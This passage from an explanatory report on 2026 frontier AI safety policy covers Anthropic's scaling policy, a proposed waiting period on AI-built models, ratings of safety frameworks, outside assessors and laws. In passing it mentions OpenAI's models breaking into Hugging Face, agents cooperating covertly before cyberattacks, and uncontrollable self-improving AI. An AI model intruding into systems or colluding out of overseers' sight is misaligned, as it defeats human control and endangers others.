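Twelve days later, Amodei (2026) defended the company's strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull others towards better practices, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". Amodei asks people who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. Amodei concedes that staying ahead also speeds up the field, but considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because it can be built safely. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

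That last sentence is a kind of promise, but it sets no test and leaves the judgement to the company. Amodei's account of the race to the top is more persuasive about practices that are easy to copy. Competitors have less reason to copy a long delay, and they may copy a weakened policy as readily as a stronger one. Williams and Freund worry that others will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return.

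Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, accepts that its biggest change was moving away from the implied promise to pause. His defence, as Williams and Freund summarise it, is largely practical: the ASL-3 protections took great effort, the highest level of security is not currently possible, and sufficient regulation does not look likely. Williams and Freund largely agree. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why, and they prefer the last. They already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, so they think less was lost than it seemed.

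They still think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before releasing any model above a certain level. Neither would have required a competitor's cooperation, so the collective-action argument does not explain why Anthropic left them out.

### Proposals to slow down together

If no developer wants to wait alone, an obvious remedy is a rule that applies to all of them. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI development, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Scientific American reported that the company gave few details, but said the leading laboratories would have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the proposal was sincere.

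The following month, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In terms of the earlier table, the tools were meant to let A and B wait without relying on each other's word.

Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and the November essay outlined a law to bring one about. Its central idea is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend, before a developer could use a significantly more capable new model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026) lists the other parts in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could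 block training as well as release, and evaluators would work inside the companies. Developers could not proceed with models that became more capable without matching gains in safety.

The wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better one, faster each time. An invented example shows what it would do. Suppose researchers need 180 days to build the next model with their old one, and can keep using the old one during the wait. If the new model doubles their speed, a wait of W days brings the total to

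W + (180 − W)/2 = 90 + W/2 days.

| Waiting period | Days to the next model if the new one doubles the speed | If it makes work ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 18 |
| 14 days | 97 | 31 |
| 60 days | 120 | 72 |
| 90 days | 135 | 99 |

The wait matters most when self-improvement is fastest. If a developer needs the new model's help to build the next one, each step takes at least as long as the waiting period, however fast the model works. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow four to six steps a year, while a wait of 14 days would allow 26.

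Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. Its staff may still use a new model for safety and security work during those 14 days. It also delayed pretraining its next model from November to at least January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) notes that 14 days is much shorter than the wait Amodei recommends for everyone, and attributes the difference to pressure from competition and investors. The six-week pretraining delay is the more substantial step. No promise about competitors appears to have required it, and Amodei says that no security incident prompted it.

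Häggström (2026) makes the philosophical objection in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If six more generations of models lead to one that nobody can control, Häggström calculates, six waits of 14 days would delay that model by 84 days. Even this overstates the delay, because it assumes no progress during the waits. In the example where the new model doubles the speed of progress, the delay would be 42 days. Häggström thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. Others have debated the same question under the name "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", which the writer Scott Alexander opposes and Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin support.

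Häggström's principle is hard to dispute if one company's pause would delay the catastrophe. But the pause would delay nothing if a more reckless company got there first, so the dispute again depends on how competitors would respond. A legally required wait would avoid this problem among American companies, but not between countries. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that US developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. In the doubling example, a wait of 60 to 90 days sets a developer back 30 to 45 days per model, so a six-month lead would be gone after four to six models if Chinese developers did not also slow down. Amodei therefore wants to combine the wait with export controls and an agreement with China.

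Others object that the November plan would benefit the leading AI companies. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry's leaders shape to protect themselves. The plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would spare small firms most of the burden, but not a company about to catch up with Anthropic.

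Enforcement may be the hardest part. An inspector would have to establish that nobody had used the new model for research during the wait, at a company where AI already writes most of the code. Somebody would also have to define "significantly greater capabilities", or a developer could train a series of slightly better models, none different enough from the last to trigger the wait.

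## How the policies are checked by outsiders and by law

An outsider judging a frontier safety policy has to ask whether it is well designed, whether the developer follows it, and whether following it makes a catastrophe less likely. The answers can differ, because a developer can ignore a well-designed policy or fully comply with one that requires almost nothing. Even a well-designed policy that the developer follows won't help if the catastrophe comes from a danger nobody thought to test for.

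Most of the available checks answer only part of this.

| Check | Good design? | Followed? | Lower risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and ratings of published policies | Yes | Mostly not | Assumed |
| Audits of procedure | No | Yes | No |
| Outside reviews of a developer's risk assessment | Partly | Partly | Yes, if the reviewers see enough evidence |
| Assessors working inside the company | Partly | Yes, within their remit | Yes, within their remit |
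| Laws that make a developer follow its own policy | Only minimum contents | Yes | No |
| Government tests before release | No | No | Yes, for the model they test |

### Ratings of the written policies

In the simplest of these checks, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR looked for nine elements in twelve policies and quoted the passages it found. Every policy had something about accountability and about how the company would update the policy. METR gave no scores, so a firm promise counts the same as a weak one. For example, xAI gets credit for a condition on halting releases, although it says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

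Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed a way to judge quality. Graders give each policy a mark from A to F on seven criteria:

- credibility: whether the policy would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it
- robustness: whether it allows for mistakes and surprises
- feasibility: whether the company can do what it promises
- compliance: whether the company is likely to do it
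- empowerment: whether the responsible staff have enough resources and independence
- transparency: whether outsiders can understand the promises and the reasons for them
- external scrutiny: whether outsiders review the policy and how the company carries it out

The rubric breaks its criteria down into 21 indicators, such as safety margins and clear ownership. Feasibility is one of the criteria, so a policy can lose marks for promising too much. When Anthropic stopped promising security it thought it couldn't achieve alone, its policy probably became more feasible but less credible under the rubric. Alaga and colleagues don't weight the criteria, so the rubric can't be used to decide which change matters more.

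"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" suggests three ways to grade companies' policies with its rubric. More than twenty experts could fill in a survey, or a smaller group could grade the policies, discuss their anonymous reasons at a workshop and grade again. Auditors with access to confidential documents could also do the grading. The workshop can reduce disagreement, but participants may just move towards the view of the best-known expert. Graders may also struggle to tell adjacent grades apart, since an A requires effort "clearly commensurate with the stakes" and a B requires effort that "appears commensurate". The paper includes sample grades only for imaginary policies.

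SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, has scored the companies' safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applies 65 criteria to the same twelve companies that METR compared. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and are grouped into identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Each criterion is scored at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, and a company that says "we may" scores lower than one that says "we will".

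Of the twelve companies, the best scored 34% and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice among its peers on each criterion would score 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without waiting for better science. No company stated what probability of severe harm it would accept, and none set a measurable standard for its misuse safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

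The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than written policies. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, one of which is safety frameworks. They used public evidence and companies' survey responses, and each expert could weight the indicators differently. The table shows the index alongside SaferAI's scores.

| Company | SaferAI, policy only (December 2025) | Index, safety frameworks (July 2026) | Index, overall (July 2026) |
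|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| G42 | 24% | – | – |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | – | – |
| Amazon | 18% | – | – |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| NVIDIA | 16% | – | – |
| Magic | 11% | – | – |
| Naver | 10% | – | – |
| Cohere | 8% | – | – |
| Z.ai | – | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | – | F | F |
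| Mistral | – | F | F |

SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced. The index uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and before the Astra decision.

### What one clause scores

OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months, is an example of what earns credit under Stelling and colleagues' criteria. Three of the criteria apply to it.

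| Criterion | What OpenAI's policy offers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Does the threshold have a number? | Five times the 2024 pace | Above 10%, which only four companies managed |
| Does the company state an acceptable risk as severity and probability? | It defines severe harm but gives no probability | 10% |
| Will it stop if the safeguards are missing? | It will halt development but says nothing about withdrawing models already in use | 50% |

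The clause does worse on safety margins, one of Alaga and colleagues' indicators of robustness. If "several months" means three, AI will have made 15 months of progress at the normal rate before the threshold applies. On Anthropic's illustrative figures, that would multiply effective compute by 9^1.25, or about 16. OpenAI's other criterion for Critical, a model that outperforms human research scientists, might apply sooner, but it isn't quantified. The clause would therefore score well with a rater who wants precision but badly with one who wants early warning. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they score whether a commitment is present, not how good it is.

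### How far the ratings can be trusted

The order of the companies depends partly on the raters' choices. Stelling and colleagues give their four groups of criteria equal weight. Leaving out governance would put OpenAI's average at 33%, ahead of Anthropic's 29%, and tie Meta with Google. With all four groups included, they rank Meta slightly ahead of Google, but a separate project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%, and the index also ranks Google higher. Stelling and colleagues say the rankings differ because they count only what a policy promises, while the other two projects also give credit for things like safety research.

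These ratings don't show how much the raters disagreed. At SaferAI, one researcher first scored each group of criteria, two others reviewed the scores, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. SaferAI does publish the quotation and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check them. The Future of Life Institute publishes averages and keeps individual marks confidential, so a score of 2.0, a C, could come from seven Cs or from three Bs, a C and three Ds.

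Both organisations also have interests of their own. SaferAI discloses that it helped G42 write its policy, which came third. The Future of Life Institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development since 2023, and one of its main recommendations to Anthropic is that the company restore its pause commitment. The campaign doesn't make the recommendation wrong, but a company that opposes pauses will find the institute's grade easy to dismiss.

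The index also gives Z.ai and Alibaba a D- for safety frameworks, although neither has published one. The institute says these grades largely reflect Chinese regulation. That is reasonable for judging how safe the companies are, but it means the "safety frameworks" grade doesn't always measure the quality of a company's framework.

### Lapses and disputes about compliance

Some lapses are easy to establish. By SaferAI's count, six companies that promised at the Seoul summit to publish a policy had not done so, including Mistral, Minimax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the usual document reporting a model's test results, although it had promised in its framework to share such results. Grok 4's hacking scores were above the limits in xAI's draft framework. xAI removed those limits from the final version, published a month later.

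Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published the model card. A group of British MPs later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google responded that the first release was experimental, but that matters less if anyone can use the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study which found that companies had kept their earlier voluntary promises best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights. Part of this gap may be a lack of public evidence, since a company can display a watermark but has good reason not to publish details of its security. This secrecy would also make it hard for outsiders to notice if a company broke its promises about weight security.

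In other cases, people agree about what happened but disagree about what the policy required. Habryka's dispute with Anthropic was about whether staff at a cloud provider count as insiders. In February 2026, the watchdog group The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without misalignment safeguards that its framework called for. OpenAI, which had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also work by themselves for long periods. Nobody outside the company had the authority to decide which reading was right.

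### Outside reviews of Anthropic's reports

One of the two kinds of outside check in Anthropic's policy is a yearly third-party review of whether the company has followed its main procedures. In version 2.2, Anthropic limited these reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that a risk assessment had reached the board on time without checking whether it was correct.

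According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy required an outside review of the Risk Report only if a model was "highly capable" and Anthropic had redacted the report significantly. The reviewer then had to say whether the redacted material changed the conclusions. Williams and Freund objected that without a required review, Anthropic would be setting its own goals, judging its own progress and choosing its own redactions. Anthropic answered that no well-established organisations existed to do more. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could have helped create some by committing to work with them.

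The compulsory review applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those past Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Such a review seemed far off in early 2026, but the company has since declared the threshold met, so outside review should now be routine for any heavily redacted report.

Anthropic had already invited METR to review some of its reports. In May 2026, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk through automating research. According to the review, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. These staff knew the model well, but they were few and all worked for the company that wanted to use it.

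METR expected Anthropic to revise the published report in response. The review therefore improved the public argument, but it came three months after Anthropic made its decision about the model.

A second case shows why reviewers need the confidential version. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the confidential version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's threshold was also set at two, so a reader of the public version would have thought the company was further from it than its staff did.

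### Assessors inside the companies

A reviewer who receives a finished report sees the evidence the company chose to include. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI started letting outside assessors gather evidence themselves.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR would have access much like an employee's, which the company compared to having examiners work inside a bank. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team has six people, who use Anthropic's offices and equipment. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which get less access and narrower rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced its own arrangement in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

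| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What they can see | Internal tools and information, much as an employee can | What each assessor's agreed scope covers |
| What they can publish | Their own risk assessments, which Anthropic can't veto | Their own findings |
| What the company can make them withhold | Sensitive details, through redactions that Anthropic describes as narrow | Confidential information |
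| Other limits | METR may disclose that Anthropic redacted something and whether a finding depended on it | OpenAI may ask for a delay in publication |

METR's wider access is most useful when something goes wrong in an unexpected place. The worst incidents of summer 2026 happened during cybersecurity tests, and an assessor hired to examine biological safeguards may never see the logs of such a test. OpenAI's arrangement has the advantage of depending less on one team's judgement, because it involves four organisations with different skills. A delay could also matter if findings about a model come out only after its release.

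On 5 November, METR published the first big assessment under Anthropic's arrangement, on how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR listed what it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the secret. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff involved thought Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast.

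Anthropic's reason is plausible, since competitors would want details of how a company speeds up its research. But the redactions have a broad effect because they remove most of the best evidence. Readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement because METR doesn't sell the models, but they still can't check the reasoning themselves.

The comparison with bank examiners also overstates METR's independence. A bank examiner has legal powers and the bank can't end the inspection, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally, but people who use its offices, equipment and permissions do depend on it to some extent. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.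 Redaction makes tests much harder to repeat.

### What the laws require

California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of these voluntary policies into legal duties. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it close to California's law. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a developer can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

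| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Developer must describe how it sets and assesses its own | Much the same as California | Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one the model has not reached |
| Weight security | Developer must describe how it protects unreleased weights | Much the same as California | Act requires adequate protection; signatories must name the attackers they defend against, including insiders |
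| Reporting | Serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger; summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | Serious incidents within 72 hours | Serious incidents, with 5 days for a theft of weights; a safety report on each model |
| Following the published policy | Required | Required | Signatories must implement their framework and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable |
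| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

Only the EU's rules directly tie the decision to proceed to a measured level of danger. The developer still defines the tiers and judges what is acceptable, though the European Commission can challenge the result. In California and New York, a capability threshold affects a release only if the developer's own policy provides for it.

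For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million (0.01% of revenue), while the EU's maximum is $300 million (3%). A $1 million fine would hardly matter to such a company if it stood to earn far more from releasing a model a week early. A public finding that it had broken its own safety policy might hurt it more.

### Whether a duty to keep promises rewards vague ones

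If the state can fine a company for breaking its own policy, the company has a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises that expert attackers will need at least 40 hours to jailbreak its model, and another promises "appropriate safeguards". Testers jailbreak both models in 20 hours. Only the developer that gave a number has clearly broken its policy, so its lawyers will probably advise removing the number.

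Policies became vaguer in 2025. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout its final framework and dropped a promise to let outside teams test its safeguards. Google had promised to update its safety cases after further tests and changes to its threat models. It now says it "may" update them if it considers this necessary. Neither company explained its changes. SB 53 was before the legislature but not yet law when the companies made them, so legal liability was at most one of several motives.

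Companies can also put their ambitions and their legal duties in separate documents. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, in addition to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues scored the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a similar role to Anthropic's compliance framework. Separate documents let a company keep an ambitious policy without risking a fine for each missed goal, but the most demanding promises may then be the ones a court can't enforce.

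Supporters of these laws can reply that a developer can't comply by publishing an empty framework. SB 53 lists subjects that every framework must cover, and a developer that makes a material change must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. That requirement would have exposed the unexplained changes at xAI and Google. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers apply even if the company has promised little. Stelling and colleagues add that the legal exposure is partly intended, because a framework that its developer can never be found to have broken doesn't hold anyone to account.

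The reply is stronger for Europe than for California. A signatory of the EU's Code has to make its risk tiers measurable, so it can't escape liability by removing every number. In California, a company can cover all the required subjects with vague words like "appropriate", and Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Regulators could address this by setting minimum standards, but they would need to know what good safeguards look like, and that is still partly unknown.

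### US federal reviews and the White House Accord

The US government has intervened in releases more directly than any of these laws require, with much less set out in writing. A June 2026 executive order set out a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licence requirement.

In practice, the government had other means of pressure. The Commerce Department used its power over exports to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from 12 June to 1 July. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, so that officials could assess its abilities, and released it publicly on 9 July. An October 2026 article in Lawfare described the result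 as a de facto licensing system.

These interventions responded to dangerous abilities, but no published threshold explained them. The White House announced a framework for testing frontier models in August but decided not to release it, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks reported in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (2026). It may make sense to keep some test questions secret, since a developer could train on them, but it makes less sense to hide the level of ability that leads to a restriction. A developer can't prepare safeguards for a limit it doesn't know, and the public can't tell whether officials treat every company alike. The Commerce Department did show that a government can stop a release within days, which no developer's own policy has yet done to a model already on sale.

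The administration has since turned to auditing. On 29 September, leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). Anthropic describes its part as a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that a federal task force met for the first time in October. The task force commissioned a report on the risks from hacking, biology and loss of control, and asked one of its members, Emil Michael, to set up a way to report incidents.

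On 3 December, Reuters reported the first deadlines under the voluntary Accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for setting standards for the controls they are meant to check. Neither deadline depends on what a model can do.
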